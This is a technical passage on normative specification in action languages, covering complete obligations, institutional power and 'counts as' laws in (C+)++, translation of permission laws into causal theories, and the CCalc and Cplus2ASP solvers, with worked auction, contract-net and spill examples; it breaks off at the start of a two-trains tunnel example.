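Oₜ gives necessary conditions for an acceptable step, and these can be uninformative. Whatever is true of every transition from a state counts as obligatory there, including things nobody could avoid. In s₁ it is obligatory, under the constraint, to work safely, to finish the work, and to do something or other. An agent choosing what to do would want a description that fits all the acceptable steps and no others. Kulicki and colleagues call this a complete obligation:

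Obl φ = □ₜ(φ ↔ greenₜ)

The formula φ must describe the transition without mentioning colours, since "do something green" would otherwise always be a correct answer. If Obl φ holds, φ implies every other obligation in that state, and any two formulas that qualify are satisfied by the same transitions. If every transition from a state is red, a formula qualifies only if no available transition satisfies it.

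If the only norm is the ban on drinking and driving together, the complete obligation is

Obl(¬drink ∨ ¬drive)

Satisfying either side of the "or" is enough for compliance and leaves the other action optional. Someone who doesn't drink, for example, may drive or not. One can also list the three acceptable combinations separately (drinking only, driving only, neither), and the obligation is then to perform exactly one of them.

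The version with the constraint, Obl†, uses greenₜ† instead of greenₜ. In the initial state of the construction contract, the two versions give:

- Obl safe_action
- Obl†(safe_action ∧ 1:work_done)

The second formula needs both halves, because the builder could work safely and miss the deadline, or finish on time by working unsafely. The example also shows that a complete obligation under the constraint need not be an obligation without it. Under Oₜ, the builder doesn't have to finish, because the safe transition to s₂ is green until the constraint is applied.

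### Getting out of a red state

The constraint has nothing to say about transitions that start in a red state. One might hold that an agent who can put things right should do so. Kulicki and colleagues express this with a complementary rule, marked ‡. It reddens a transition from a red state to a red state if some green transition from the same starting state leads to a green one:

redₜ‡ = redₜ ∨ (0:redₛ ∧ 1:redₛ ∧ 0:◇ₜ(1:greenₛ ∧ greenₜ))

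◇ₜφ means that at least one transition of type φ leaves the state. For comparison, they also define a rule in Meyer's spirit, redₜ⋆ = redₜ ∨ 1:redₛ, which reddens every transition into a red state. The three rules treat the earlier examples differently:

| Transition | † (green-green-green) | ‡ (recovery) | ⋆ (Meyer-like) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing 20 euro at a balance of 10 | red | green | red |
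| Depositing 10 euro at a balance of −20 | green | green | red |
| The woman moving while the men are in different rooms | green | red | red |
| Red transitions in the two-room example | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The deposit stays green under the recovery rule because no single step from −20 reaches a permitted balance. For the same reason, the rule doesn't forbid a debtor who cannot pay in full from making part payments. In the two-room example, a single step can always reach a permitted state because either man can join the other, so the woman's four moves between red states become red.

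The † and ‡ rules never conflict, because one applies only to green starting states and the other only to red ones. Kulicki and colleagues describe their combination as a corrected form of Meyer's rule, and note that one can define an obligation operator that uses both. They are less confident about the recovery rule than about the green-green-green constraint, and warn that the recovery rule may not suit systems with several agents. Suppose, in the example of the bank with two customers, that one customer has a balance of −10, the other has 50, and only one of them acts at a time. Because the overdrawn customer could bring the bank to a green state by depositing 10 euro, the recovery rule makes any deposit or withdrawal by the other customer red. Sergot raised this same result as an objection to Meyer.

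## Specifying the power to act separately from permission

A church may forbid its priests to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to bring up their children in the faith. If a priest marries such a couple without the promise, the church can reprimand him, but the marriage is valid. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, take this case from the philosopher David Makinson and add that a priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony still has the power to marry people.

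A specification needs to represent separately whether an agent is physically able to do an act, whether the act has official effect, and whether it is permitted. In C+, laws such as `nonexecutable` determine physical ability, and permission laws determine what is permitted. Official effect depends on *institutional power*, which an agent has when the rules of an institution (a legal system, a club, an auction house) let it create official facts, usually by a specified kind of act. In an example from Artikis, Sergot and Pitt's *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, someone closes a meeting by banging the table with a mallet. Anyone with a mallet can bang the table, but doing so closes the meeting only if that person has the power to close it.

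The distinction matters when trying to stop unwanted behaviour. An auction house that wants to discourage bids out of turn can block the messages, declare such bids void, or accept them and penalise the bidder. Blocking the messages removes a physical ability and voiding the bids removes a power, but penalising the bidder leaves both in place. Artikis and colleagues treat sanctions as a fourth level of the specification.

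An agent can have the power to perform an action without having permission, and the reverse is also possible. In a protocol by Artikis and Pitt for sharing a resource, the chair has the power to give the floor to anyone who has asked for it, but is permitted to give it only to the best candidate. Another protocol might permit people to bid at any time, even though most of their bids would have no effect.

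Whoever writes the specification has some choice about where to draw the line between physical ability and power. Artikis and Sergot specify NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods, so that a consumer can send a payment order only if the account, including any overdraft, covers the price. They mention an alternative in which the consumer can always send the order, but the server can transfer the money only if the funds are there.

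### One act counting as another

(C+)++ expresses official effect with laws of the form `A counts as B if G`: wherever G holds, doing A is also, by the conventions of the institution, doing B. In Sergot's republic, where a child of a citizen becomes a citizen at birth, the laws for a child C with parents P and Q are:

`birth(C,P,Q) causes happy(P) ∧ happy(Q)`
`birth(C,P,Q) counts as gain_citizenship(C) if citizen(P) ∨ citizen(Q)`
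`gain_citizenship(C) causes citizen(C)`

Every birth makes the parents happy. If either parent is a citizen, the same transition also counts as an acquisition of citizenship, and that acquisition makes the child a citizen.

A single `causes` law from birth to citizenship would give the same result here, but the acquisition would then have no name, and a name is useful for writing prohibitions. Suppose the republic forbids couples to have a second child. This prohibition colours those births red without forbidding the acquisition of citizenship as such, which can also happen by naturalisation. A prohibition on `gain_citizenship(C)` would instead colour red both naturalisations and every birth that counts as an acquisition.

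Formally, `A counts as B` is a special kind of fluent, true or false in each state, and the transition system has to satisfy this condition:

if s ⊨ (A counts as B), (s, e, s′) ∈ R and e ⊨ A, then e ⊨ B

The translation into C+ adds one action constraint for each such fluent:

`B if A ∧ (A counts as B)`

This law supplies a reason for B, and B's own laws then supply its effects. The converse doesn't hold, so A doesn't count as B merely because the two always happen to occur together. Because "counts as" is a fluent, actions can change it, so an appointment can give someone a power and a dismissal can remove it.

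### Official acts that nobody performs

In another of Sergot's examples, waving a flag may count as starting a race. The action `wave` is exogenous, and what the graph contains depends on how the author declares `start`:

| Declaration of `start` | Steps possible when waving counts as starting | Steps possible when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| false by default | neither; both | neither; wave only |
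| exogenous | neither; both; start only | neither; both; wave only; start only |

In the "start only" steps the race starts although nobody has done anything that could start it. Sergot's term for this is an *unsupported institutional action*. It arises because the exogenous declaration supplies a reason for `start` out of nowhere. If waving a flag and firing a gun are the only ways to start a race, the following law removes these steps:

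`nonexecutable start ∧ ¬wave ∧ ¬shoot`

Sergot considered building this restriction into the language but left it to whoever writes the description, because the description may not list every way of performing an official act.

However, the law only requires that somebody waves or shoots, whether or not waving or shooting currently counts as starting. If `start` is exogenous, a spectator's wave could still coincide with a start. The declaration `default ¬start` also rules this out, provided that no other law gives a reason for `start`.

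### The boy who offers to sell the car

Ordinary language often uses one word for an attempt and for its success. Sergot's example is Jeremy, aged 10, who offers to sell his father's car to Alex. People would say that Jeremy "made an offer", although a child has no power to sell the car and the offer is void. (C+)++ examples therefore use two action constants. `X signals α` means that X attempts α, successfully or not, and `X:α` means that X actually does it. Institutional power is the link between them:

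`pow(X, α)` abbreviates `(X signals α) counts as (X:α)`

Jeremy's father wants the boy to stop making such offers. The law for this has to target the attempt:

`not-permitted Jeremy signals offer(Jeremy, Y, car)`

A law against the successful act, `Jeremy:offer(Jeremy, Y, car)`, would have no effect. Jeremy cannot succeed, so the graph contains no transition for that law to redden, and the boy could go on pestering the neighbours without breaking a rule. An institution can also forbid everyone to make offers without the power to do so. For every offer α, the law is:

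`not-permitted X signals α if ¬pow(X, α)`

Sergot thinks that in practice one would forbid only obviously invalid offers, presumably because people can't always know whether they have the power.

The priest does have the power, so a rule can forbid the successful act directly. The same choice arises with obligations. If Charles must tell his superior, Clare, whenever he makes a bid, whoever writes the rule must decide whether this includes invalid bids.

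### An auction

Sergot's main example of institutional power is an auction in which players can open the bidding, raise the current bid, withdraw, or revoke their own last bid. No single opening bid or raise may exceed a fixed maximum. The word "may" in these rules refers only to power, so a player who bids without the power to do so breaks no rule, but the bid has no effect.

| Act | Who has the power | What changes if the act is valid |
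|---|---|---|
| open(N) | any player still in the auction, if there is no current bid | the player becomes current bidder, and the bid is N |
| raise(N) | any player still in the auction except the current bidder | the player becomes current bidder, and the bid rises by N |
| withdraw | any player still in the auction except the current bidder | the player is out for good |
| revoke | the player who made the last valid bid, until someone makes another | the previous bid and bidder return, and the power to revoke ends |

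Each row becomes one or more laws about power and some ordinary `causes` laws about the successful act. For opening the bidding they are:

`pow(X, open(N)) if player(X) ∧ ¬withdrawn(X) ∧ 0<N≤Max ∧ current_bid=none`
`X:open(N) causes current_bidder=X`
`X:open(N) causes current_bid=N`

The attempts are exogenous, but the successful acts are not. A further law, `nonexecutable (X:α) ∧ ¬(X signals α)`, prevents anyone from succeeding without trying. The description also needs `default ¬(X:α)`, which Sergot leaves unstated, to supply a reason when an act does not take place.

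The first three powers depend only on the current state, so Sergot defines them with static laws and makes them false by default. For the power to revoke it is easier to say which acts create it and which end it. Opening and raising have `pow(X, revoke)` as a further effect, revoking has `¬pow(X, revoke)`, and a raise also ends the previous bidder's power:

`X:raise(N) causes ¬pow(Y, revoke) if pow(Y, revoke)`

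This power has to be inertial. If it were false by default like the others, it would lapse as soon as another player withdrew. Revocation also requires extra fluents that store the previous bid and bidder.

As printed, the laws allow some odd auctions. The power to raise doesn't require a current bid, so a player can "raise" before anyone has opened and become current bidder while the bid is still `none`. Adding `current_bid≠none` to the condition fixes this. Another problem arises if Ann opens at 50, Ben raises by 10, Ann withdraws, and Ben revokes. The previous bid returns, so Ann is now the current bidder in an auction she has left. Each of the four acts is valid when it takes place, and the plain-English rules don't specify what should happen. A satisfiability solver can find such runs by searching for a state in which the current bidder has withdrawn.

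Instances of "counts as" can form chains. If Bob bids on behalf of Charles, one law is enough:

`Bob signals raise(N) counts as Charles signals raise(N)`

When Charles has the power to raise, Bob's signal counts as Charles's signal, which counts as Charles's raise. This works only if Bob has no power to bid on his own account. Otherwise the same signal would make both men the current bidder. No state has two current bidders, so the transition wouldn't exist and Bob couldn't signal at all. For the same reason, two players who both have the power to raise can't signal raises in the same step.

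### The starter's raised hand

Sergot discusses this difficulty using a different race, in which the starter raises a hand. Suppose that `raise_hand counts as start_race`, and that `start_race` is nonexecutable when the runners aren't ready. Since every raised hand starts the race, these rules imply that the starter is physically unable to raise a hand until the runners are ready, which is absurd.

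One response is to weaken the logic so that an act that counts as another is normally, but not always, an instance of it. Sergot attributes this view to Gelati and colleagues. *A Computational Framework for Non-Monotonic Agency, Institutionalised Power and Multi-Agent Systems*, by Governatori and Rotolo, builds such a system on defeasible logic, in which a stronger rule can defeat the conclusion of a weaker one. In their auction example, raising a hand once the auction has begun counts as bidding, and a bid results in an offer, unless another rule prevents this.

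Sergot replies that the mistake lies in the description. If a race can't start unless the runners are ready, then it was never true that raising a hand counts as starting it. The correct law has a condition:

`raise_hand counts as start_race if runners_ready`

When the runners aren't ready, the hand now goes up and nothing else happens. A specification can still state the conditions as general rules with exceptions, because C+ supports defaults. But the consequence has no exceptions, so where A counts as B, every A is a B.

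The reply's logic is convincing, and it keeps the effects of B tied to A. But whoever writes the specification must find all the conditions, and if they miss one, the graph loses transitions, including any in which the starter raises a hand too early, which the rules of the race forbid. Sergot regards an unexpectedly impossible action as a sign of a flaw that software should help to find, but to find this one, somebody has to ask whether the starter can always raise a hand.

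### A contract net in two languages

Artikis and colleagues specified and ran a larger protocol, a version of the contract net, in which a manager invites bids for a task. The manager is a cartographer who calls for proposals to map a region, and explorers submit bids. The cartographer then awards the task to one explorer, rejects all the bids, or starts a new round. The winner must report the result, and the cartographer must then pay. Deadlines end each stage.

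The specification is in ordinary C+ and represents power, permission, obligation and sanctions as fluents. An explorer has the power to bid if the cartographer has issued a valid call, the bid is for a related task, the deadline hasn't passed, and the explorer hasn't already made a valid bid in that round. In this protocol, agents have permission to perform exactly the acts they have the power to perform. Failing to meet an obligation, such as reporting on time, leads to a sanction, which the system only records.

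Exactly one event happens in each step. With n explorers and at most r rounds, the longest run has 2nr + r + n + 5 steps, which is 22 for three explorers and two rounds. The Causal Calculator answered three kinds of question about this case:

- *Prediction* works out what holds after a given series of events. After all three explorers have bid and the deadline has passed, the cartographer can validly reject the first explorer. The cartographer then still has the power to award or reject the other two bids, but can no longer issue a new call.
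- *Planning* queries can show that a kind of state is out of reach. The program found no run of up to 22 steps in which an explorer has to report on a task without having won it. Because no run is longer, this proves that it can't happen.
- *Postdiction* works backwards. If the cartographer gains the power to award the task to the first explorer in a single step, that step must have been the bidding deadline, and the explorer must already have made a valid bid.

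Another planning query found no state in which an agent has a power without permission to use it, but that follows directly from the law that equates power with permission. The C+ version also leaves out invalid acts for simplicity. Since the forbidden acts are exactly the invalid ones, its graph contains no forbidden acts, and the only misconduct it can represent is a failure to meet an obligation.

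The second version uses the *event calculus*, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. It works with a timeline instead of a graph of states. The input is a narrative, a list of events with their times, and rules specify which fluents each event initiates or terminates. A fluent holds at time T if an earlier event initiated it, or it held at the start, and no event before T has terminated it since. Artikis and colleagues implemented this in the logic programming language Prolog, in a program called the Society Visualiser, and ran it on the following narrative with explorers e1, e2 and e3:

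| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | call for proposals | all three explorers can bid |
| 2 | e2 bids | e2 can't bid again in this round |
| 3 | bidding deadline | e1 and e3 lose the power to bid |
| 4 | e1 bids | none, because e1 has no power to bid |
| 5 | second call | all three can bid again |
| 6 | e2 bids | e2 can't bid again in this round |
| 7 | bidding deadline | the cartographer can award the task to e2 or reject the bid |
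| 8 | award to e2 | the cartographer has no powers left |
| 9 | timeout after the award | e2 must report the result |
| 10 | reporting deadline | the obligation ends and e2 incurs a sanction |

Unlike the C+ version, this one includes an invalid act, the bid at time 4. The bid is also forbidden, but e1 incurs no sanction because the rules attach sanctions only to unmet obligations. The last row depends on the convention that a fluent still holds at the moment an event terminates it, so the obligation still holds at time 10, when the sanction rule checks for it.

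The Causal Calculator was too slow to compute agents' current powers and obligations while the protocol was running. It spent most of its time translating the laws and had to redo some of that work whenever an agent joined or a new task came up. The Prolog program was fast enough and scaled better with more participants and rounds, but it could only predict, and couldn't search for a run that leads to a bad state the way the planning queries do. Artikis and Sergot later chose the event calculus for NetBill because it was more efficient at run time than C+ or nC+.

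## Translating the laws into a causal theory and solving it

The Causal Calculator (CCalc), which Artikis and colleagues used for the contract net, turns the C+ laws into a causal theory, turns that theory into a propositional formula, and passes the formula to a satisfiability solver, rather than searching a graph of states. Permission laws need only a few extra rules in the causal theory, but one of these rules has no equivalent in C+.

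### Causal theories

A causal theory is a set of rules of the form F ⇐ G, where the head F and the body G are formulas. In *Logical Properties of Nonmonotonic Causal Theories and the Action Language C+*, Sergot and Craven read such a rule as "if G, then F has a cause". This is weaker than saying G causes F.

The theory has constants with values, but no built-in notion of time, state or action. An interpretation gives every constant one of its values. To test whether an interpretation X is a model of a theory Γ, one first collects the heads of all rules whose bodies are true in X. This set is the *reduct* of Γ under X:

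Γ^X = { F : F ⇐ G is a rule of Γ and X ⊨ G }

X is a model of Γ if X is the only interpretation that satisfies every formula in the reduct Γ^X. So everything that has a cause must be true in X, and everything true in X must have a cause. If the reduct left the value of some constant open, a second interpretation would also satisfy it.

Sergot and Craven illustrate this with two true-or-false constants and three rules:

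`p ⇐ q`
`q ⇐ q`
`¬q ⇐ ¬q`

| Interpretation X | Reduct | Interpretations that satisfy the reduct | Is X a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | p, q | only (p, q) | yes |
| p, ¬q | ¬q | (p, ¬q) and (¬p, ¬q) | no |
| ¬p, q | p, q | only (p, q) | no |
| ¬p, ¬q | ¬q | (p, ¬q) and (¬p, ¬q) | no |

When q is false, no rule gives a cause for either value of p, so the second and fourth rows fail. Adding the rule `¬p ⇐ ¬p` turns the fourth row into a model, because its reduct now contains ¬p as well. Causal theories are called nonmonotonic because an extra rule can add models as well as remove them, whereas an extra premise in classical logic can only remove them. A rule of the form F ⇐ F makes F a default, and Sergot and Craven prove that adding such a rule never removes a model.

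Rules also have a direction. F ⇐ G implies ⊥ ⇐ G ∧ ¬F, which excludes any model where G holds without F. The converse fails because a rule with the head ⊥ gives no cause for anything. Sergot illustrates this in C+ with a lottery example in which dead people cannot be rich. The laws `¬rich if ¬alive` and `⊥ if rich ∧ ¬alive` allow the same states. But under the second law, a rich person can die only if they lose their money in the same step, since nothing else gives a cause for ¬rich.

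### Adding time

A causal theory can describe runs of a fixed length m once every constant has a separate copy for each point in time. A fluent f becomes f[0], f[1], …, f[m], and an action constant a becomes a[0], …, a[m−1]. F[i] stands for the formula F with the stamp i on each of its constants. The three forms of C+ law, and the most common abbreviations, then become the following rules:

| C+ law | Causal rule | Values of i |
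|---|---|---|
| `F if G` (static law) | F[i] ⇐ G[i] | 0 to m |
| `A if G` (action constraint) | A[i] ⇐ G[i] | 0 to m−1 |
| `F if G after H` | F[i+1] ⇐ G[i+1] ∧ H[i] | 0 to m−1 |
| `inertial f` | f[i+1]=v ⇐ f[i+1]=v ∧ f[i]=v, for every v | 0 to m−1 |
| `A causes F if H` | F[i+1] ⇐ A[i] ∧ H[i] | 0 to m−1 |
| `nonexecutable A if H` | ⊥ ⇐ A[i] ∧ H[i] | 0 to m−1 |
| `exogenous a` | a[i]=v ⇐ a[i]=v, for every v | 0 to m−1 |

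The inertia rule never prevents a change. If something turns a light off, the body of the rule for the value "on" is false, so the rule has no effect.

No step leads into the first state, so dynamic laws cannot give causes for the values at time 0. The translation therefore adds f[0]=v ⇐ f[0]=v for every value v of every *simple* fluent f. It adds no such rule for C+'s *statically determined* fluents, because static laws alone must fix their values. In Craven's doorbell example, the circuit is a simple fluent and the bell is a statically determined one.

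(Craven's list of rules includes inertia for every simple fluent and exogeneity for every action, whether or not the author has declared them. Taken literally, that list would make it pointless to delete `inertial happy` from the description of the rich and the happy. Sergot's translation, which the table follows, adds these rules only where the description calls for them.)

Sergot proves that the models of the resulting theory correspond exactly to the runs of length m. Runs of length 0 are states, and runs of length 1 are transitions. A step with several possible outcomes gives one model for each outcome. The uniqueness condition allows this because it only requires each model to be the only interpretation that satisfies its own reduct.

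### Rules for red and green

Five kinds of rule determine the values of Sergot's colour constants, `status` for states and `trans` for transitions:

| Source | Causal rule |
|---|---|
| `not-permitted F` | status[i]=red ⇐ F[i] |
| states are green by default | status[i]=green ⇐ status[i]=green |
| `not-permitted A if G` | trans[i]=red ⇐ A[i] ∧ G[i] |
| transitions are green by default | trans[i]=green ⇐ trans[i]=green |
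| green-green-green constraint | trans[i]=red ⇐ status[i]=green ∧ status[i+1]=red |

For the longer form, `not-permitted A if F after G`, the body of the third rule also contains F[i+1].

If a state breaks a state permission law, an interpretation that colours it green has both `status=red` and `status=green` in its reduct, and no interpretation satisfies both. If the state breaks no law, an interpretation that colours it red contains a value without a cause. Each state therefore has exactly one possible colour. Sergot and Craven prove in general that adding an exception to the body of a default makes no difference if another rule already gives a cause for the opposite, so the default rules don't need to list their exceptions.

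These should normally be the only rules with `status` or `trans` in the head. `status` has to be statically determined, because if it were a simple fluent, the translation would add status[0]=red ⇐ status[0]=red, and a run could start in a red state that breaks no law. `trans` must not be exogenous, because a transition could then be red without breaking any law.

No rule derives the colour of a state from the colour of a transition, so the states get their colours first, as the bank example required.

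### Literal completion

Testing every interpretation against its reduct would take far too long for all but tiny theories. For definite theories (the conditions are the same as for action descriptions) there is a shortcut called *literal completion*. For each atom A, one takes all the rules with the head A, joins their bodies G₁, …, Gₙ with "or", and writes:

A ↔ G₁ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ

If no rule has the head A, the formula is A ↔ ⊥, so A is false. Each rule ⊥ ⇐ F contributes the formula ¬F. Constants with only one possible value need no formula. Giunchiglia and colleagues proved that the classical models of the completion are exactly the models of the causal theory.

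The literals p and ¬p each get their own formula in the completion. If the only rule is p ⇐ q, the completion consists of p ↔ q, ¬p ↔ ⊥, q ↔ ⊥ and ¬q ↔ ⊥. The first formula alone would have two models, but the last two contradict each other, so the completion has none. This is expected, because the theory has no cause for either value of q.

A solver works with true-or-false constants, so a constant with more than two values must be replaced by several constants, one for each value, and a formula requiring exactly one of them to be true. A definite description stays definite when permission laws are added, because every rule in the table of colours has a single atom as its head.

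### A spill, worked in full

Consider a floor that stays wet once somebody has poured water on it. The fluent `spill` is true when there is water on the floor, and the norm forbids this state:

`inertial spill`
`exogenous pour`
`pour causes spill`
`not-permitted spill`

For runs of one step, the causal theory has thirteen rules. Four leave the starting state and the action open:

`spill[0] ⇐ spill[0]`
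`¬spill[0] ⇐ ¬spill[0]`
`pour[0] ⇐ pour[0]`
`¬pour[0] ⇐ ¬pour[0]`

Three determine the resulting state:

`spill[1] ⇐ pour[0]`
`spill[1] ⇐ spill[1] ∧ spill[0]`
`¬spill[1] ⇐ ¬spill[1] ∧ ¬spill[0]`

The other six determine the colours:

`status[0]=red ⇐ spill[0]`
`status[1]=red ⇐ spill[1]`
`status[0]=green ⇐ status[0]=green`
`status[1]=green ⇐ status[1]=green`
`trans[0]=green ⇐ trans[0]=green`
`trans[0]=red ⇐ status[0]=green ∧ status[1]=red`

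There are six constants with two values each, so the completion has twelve formulas. Seven of them have the form A ↔ A and exclude nothing:

`spill[0] ↔ spill[0]`
`¬spill[0] ↔ ¬spill[0]`
`pour[0] ↔ pour[0]`
`¬pour[0] ↔ ¬pour[0]`
`status[0]=green ↔ status[0]=green`
`status[1]=green ↔ status[1]=green`
`trans[0]=green ↔ trans[0]=green`

The remaining five do the work:

`spill[1] ↔ pour[0] ∨ (spill[1] ∧ spill[0])`
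`¬spill[1] ↔ ¬spill[1] ∧ ¬spill[0]`
`status[0]=red ↔ spill[0]`
`status[1]=red ↔ spill[1]`
`trans[0]=red ↔ status[0]=green ∧ status[1]=red`

By the first formula, pouring leads to a spill, and a spill at time 1 requires either pouring or an earlier spill. By the second, a floor that is dry at time 1 was dry at time 0. Together they amount to spill[1] ↔ pour[0] ∨ spill[0]. The starting state and the action therefore determine everything else, and of the 64 interpretations only four are models:

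| Model | spill[0] | pour[0] | spill[1] | status[0] | status[1] | trans[0] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | green | green | green |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | green | red | **red** |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | red | red | green |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | red | red | green |

We get the same answer from the reduct. Under model 2 it consists of ¬spill[0], pour[0], spill[1], status[0]=green, status[1]=red and trans[0]=red, so each constant has one value. If trans[0] were changed to green, the reduct would contain both trans[0]=red and trans[0]=green, and no interpretation could satisfy it.

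In model 4 someone pours more water onto a wet floor. The transition is green because the constraint applies only to steps that start in a green state. To forbid this as well, one adds an action permission law:

`not-permitted pour if spill`

It translates to trans[0]=red ⇐ pour[0] ∧ spill[0], and only one formula of the completion changes:

`trans[0]=red ↔ (status[0]=green ∧ status[1]=red) ∨ (pour[0] ∧ spill[0])`

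The four models still describe the same four transitions, but the transition in model 4 is now red. Nobody in this description can mop the floor, and leaving the water where it is breaks no rule about actions, since model 3 stays green.

### Why C+ cannot express the constraint

The rule for the green-green-green constraint has a conclusion about the step at time i and a condition on the colour of the state at time i+1. C+ has no law of this form. An action constraint can have `trans=red` as its head, but its body can refer only to the starting state and the label. A fluent dynamic law can have a condition on the resulting state, but then its head must be about that state too. Sergot explains that the designers left out such rules deliberately, because causes that come later than their effects conflict with the strong notion of causation behind C+. For the same reason, C+ cannot express the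 longer form of action permission law, which includes a condition on the result.

Two laws that C+ does allow look like substitutes:

`⊥ if status=red after trans=green ∧ status=green`
`status=green after trans=green ∧ status=green`

Sergot points out that the transition systems the substitutes define satisfy the constraint but have the wrong colours. In the spill example, `not-permitted spill` is the only norm. Without the original rule, `trans=red` has no cause, so every transition is green. The first substitute then excludes model 2, which leaves three models and makes pouring water on a dry floor impossible instead of forbidden.

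The second substitute has `status` in the head of a fluent dynamic law, which C+ permits only for simple fluents. The initial state can then be either colour, except that a state with a wet floor must still be red. The theory has five models, all with green transitions. Pouring water on a dry floor is possible again, but only if the initial state is red. This is the mistake from the bank example, where the constraint coloured the starting state red instead of the transition.

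In such a small description the author could write `not-permitted pour if ¬spill` by hand, but in a larger one they could easily miss a way of reaching a red state. Sergot instead adds the missing rule directly to the causal theory, where rules may refer to any times, and expects tools like CCalc to need only minor changes.

### CCalc and iCCalc

CCalc is written in Prolog. Norman McCain wrote the original version for a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas in 1997, and version 2 accepts C+. Given an action description D, a length m and a query Q, the program builds the completion, adds Q, converts the result to the input format of a satisfiability solver and displays the solver's answers as runs. In symbols, it looks for models of

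comp(Γ_m) ∪ {Q}

where Γ_m is the causal theory of D for length m. The query is a formula over the time-stamped constants. For the spill example with both norms, the query `trans[0]=red` returns two runs, models 2 and 4.

As in the Yale shooting example, one checks a general claim by asking for a counterexample. Suppose the claim is that nobody who starts with a dry floor and takes a permitted step ends up with a wet one. The query is then:

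`¬spill[0] ∧ trans[0]=green ∧ spill[1]`

No model satisfies it, so the claim is true of every one-step run. Here the result extends to runs of any length, because each step of a longer run is itself a one-step run. If the floor is dry at the start and every step is green, the floor is dry after each step.

Most unsatisfiable answers prove less, because they cover only runs of exactly the given length. If a bucket overflows at the fifth pour, a query about four-step runs from an empty bucket will find no spill. A query can also miss a breach that leads to a state with no outgoing transitions, because the run ends before reaching length m. Querying every length from 0 to m avoids this second problem.

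A query can also be unsatisfiable for the wrong reason. To prove that pouring always causes a spill, one checks that there is no run with pour[0] and ¬spill[1]. But there would also be no such run if a faulty law made pouring impossible, so it helps to check first that a run exists when pour[0] is the only condition.

For planning, the query describes the initial state and the goal, and the program tries longer and longer runs until the solver finds one that satisfies the query. Sergot calls this rather simplistic. Such a run shows only that the goal is possible, so in the lottery example "win the lottery" counts as a plan for getting rich.

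Craven and Sergot reimplemented CCalc as iCCalc, which adds a check to reject plans that succeed by luck. After finding a run, iCCalc tests whether every run of the same length with the same actions by the planning agents also reaches the goal. However, if the first action has two possible outcomes and the second action is impossible after one of them, no complete run passes through that outcome, so the test doesn't detect that the plan can get stuck.

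iCCalc also has built-in support for nC+ and for Craven's access policies. Authors can use ordinary Prolog in their descriptions, which makes large systems easier to specify, and can export the transition system as a diagram. Users of the commercial SICStus Prolog can choose between its built-in Boolean solver and an external one called clasp, which did much better in Craven's first experiments.

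### Running C+ with answer set solvers

Newer software replaces the satisfiability solver with an answer set solver. Babb and Lee (2013), in *Cplus2ASP*, describe the second version of a system that accepts CCalc's input language and translates it into a logic program. The main difficulty is that answer set solvers reject circular support, whereas causal theories rely on rules like F ⇐ F. Babb and Lee therefore translate a causal rule F ⇐ G as:

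F ← ¬¬G

The double negation tests whether G is true without demanding a separate derivation of it. For the wet floor, the positive half of inertia becomes:

`spill[1] ← ¬¬spill[1] ∧ spill[0]`

The condition on time 0 needs no double negation, because nothing at time 1 can support a conclusion about time 0. The double negation also explains why the laws `f if g` and `g if f` can support each other in C+ but not in AL_d.

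When CCalc tries a longer run, it starts again from the beginning. By default Cplus2ASP keeps the program for the first k steps, adds the rules for one more, and replaces only the query about the final state. The solver can also reuse what it has learned from the shorter runs. Babb and Lee compared the two systems on standard planning problems, adding up the time for every run length from zero to the one shown:

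| Problem | Steps | CCalc | Cplus2ASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on a road network | 11 | 880 s | 17 s |
| Stacking blocks, with costs for actions | 8 | 136 s | 3.6 s |
| Steering a spacecraft | 3 | 174 s | 2.3 s |
| Ferrying wolves and sheep across a river | 16 | 39 s | 0.9 s |

Babb and Lee didn't test iCCalc, and the comparison isn't entirely fair to CCalc, which ran with an older satisfiability solver. But a faster solver would have made little difference in these four problems. On the road network, for example, CCalc took 879 seconds to prepare the formula and one second to solve it. Artikis and colleagues had the same trouble with the contract net.

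Cplus2ASP has no permission laws of its own. Authors can write the state permission laws, the shorter action permission laws and the green defaults as ordinary C+ laws about `status` and `trans`, but they still have to deal with the green-green-green constraint. One way is to leave it out of the description and put it into the queries. Instead of asking for trans[i]=red, one asks for:

`trans[i]=red ∨ (status[i]=green ∧ status[i+1]=red)`

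This works as long as no law has `trans` in its body, and it corresponds to the atom redₜ† of Kulicki and colleagues. The other way is to use an option that saves the translated program to a file, add the missing rule by hand, and resume from there.

### Which of these tools are still maintained

Little suggests that anyone is still developing these tools. Texas Action Group's *The Causal Calculator*, the home page of CCalc, lists the group as maintainer and offers version 2.0r2, with solvers compiled for Linux and for SunOS, an operating system that Sun replaced with Solaris in the 1990s. The page also directs readers to Cplus2ASP. The group's later project MAD, which lets users split a description into modules and can produce input for CCalc, had its last listed revision in March 2009, according to University of Texas at Austin's *MAD*.

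Craven offered iCCalc as a free download from a personal page at Imperial College. The later systems build on CCalc's input language instead of iCCalc's.

For plain C+, Cplus2ASP is the best place to start, though it isn't new either. Arizona State University's *Cplus2ASP v3.1* lists two maintainers, has a copyright notice for 2010 to 2013 and gives a GitHub repository for installation. This version runs on the answer set solver Clingo 4. Babb and Lee also extended the system to their language BC+, and a command-line option selects between the two languages. Their article on BC+ first came out in 2015 and went online again in 2025, so the later date doesn't indicate recent work on the software.

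Old CCalc files may not all work in the new system, so they are worth testing before anyone relies on it. Babb and Lee describe the input language of version 2 as fully compatible with CCalc's, but the home page of version 3.1 still calls the translator a prototype that lacks some of the more advanced features.

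## Checking whether the norms achieve their purpose

A rule about entering a railway tunnel is meant to prevent collisions. It can fail because trains that obey it still collide, or because they never get through. Sergot tests for collisions in a small example from research on *social laws*, which are constraints that stop agents from interfering with each other. The norms in the example pass this test, but they can leave both trains waiting forever, and detecting that requires a different test.

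### Two trains and a tunnel

Train a runs clockwise round a double track and train b runs anticlockwise. In the tunnel the two tracks merge into one. Each train is at W (outside the western end), in the tunnel (t) or at E (outside the eastern end), and in every step it either goes or stays. The laws for train a begin with these three:

`inertial loc(a)`
`exogenous a`
`a=go causes loc(a)=t if loc(a)=W`

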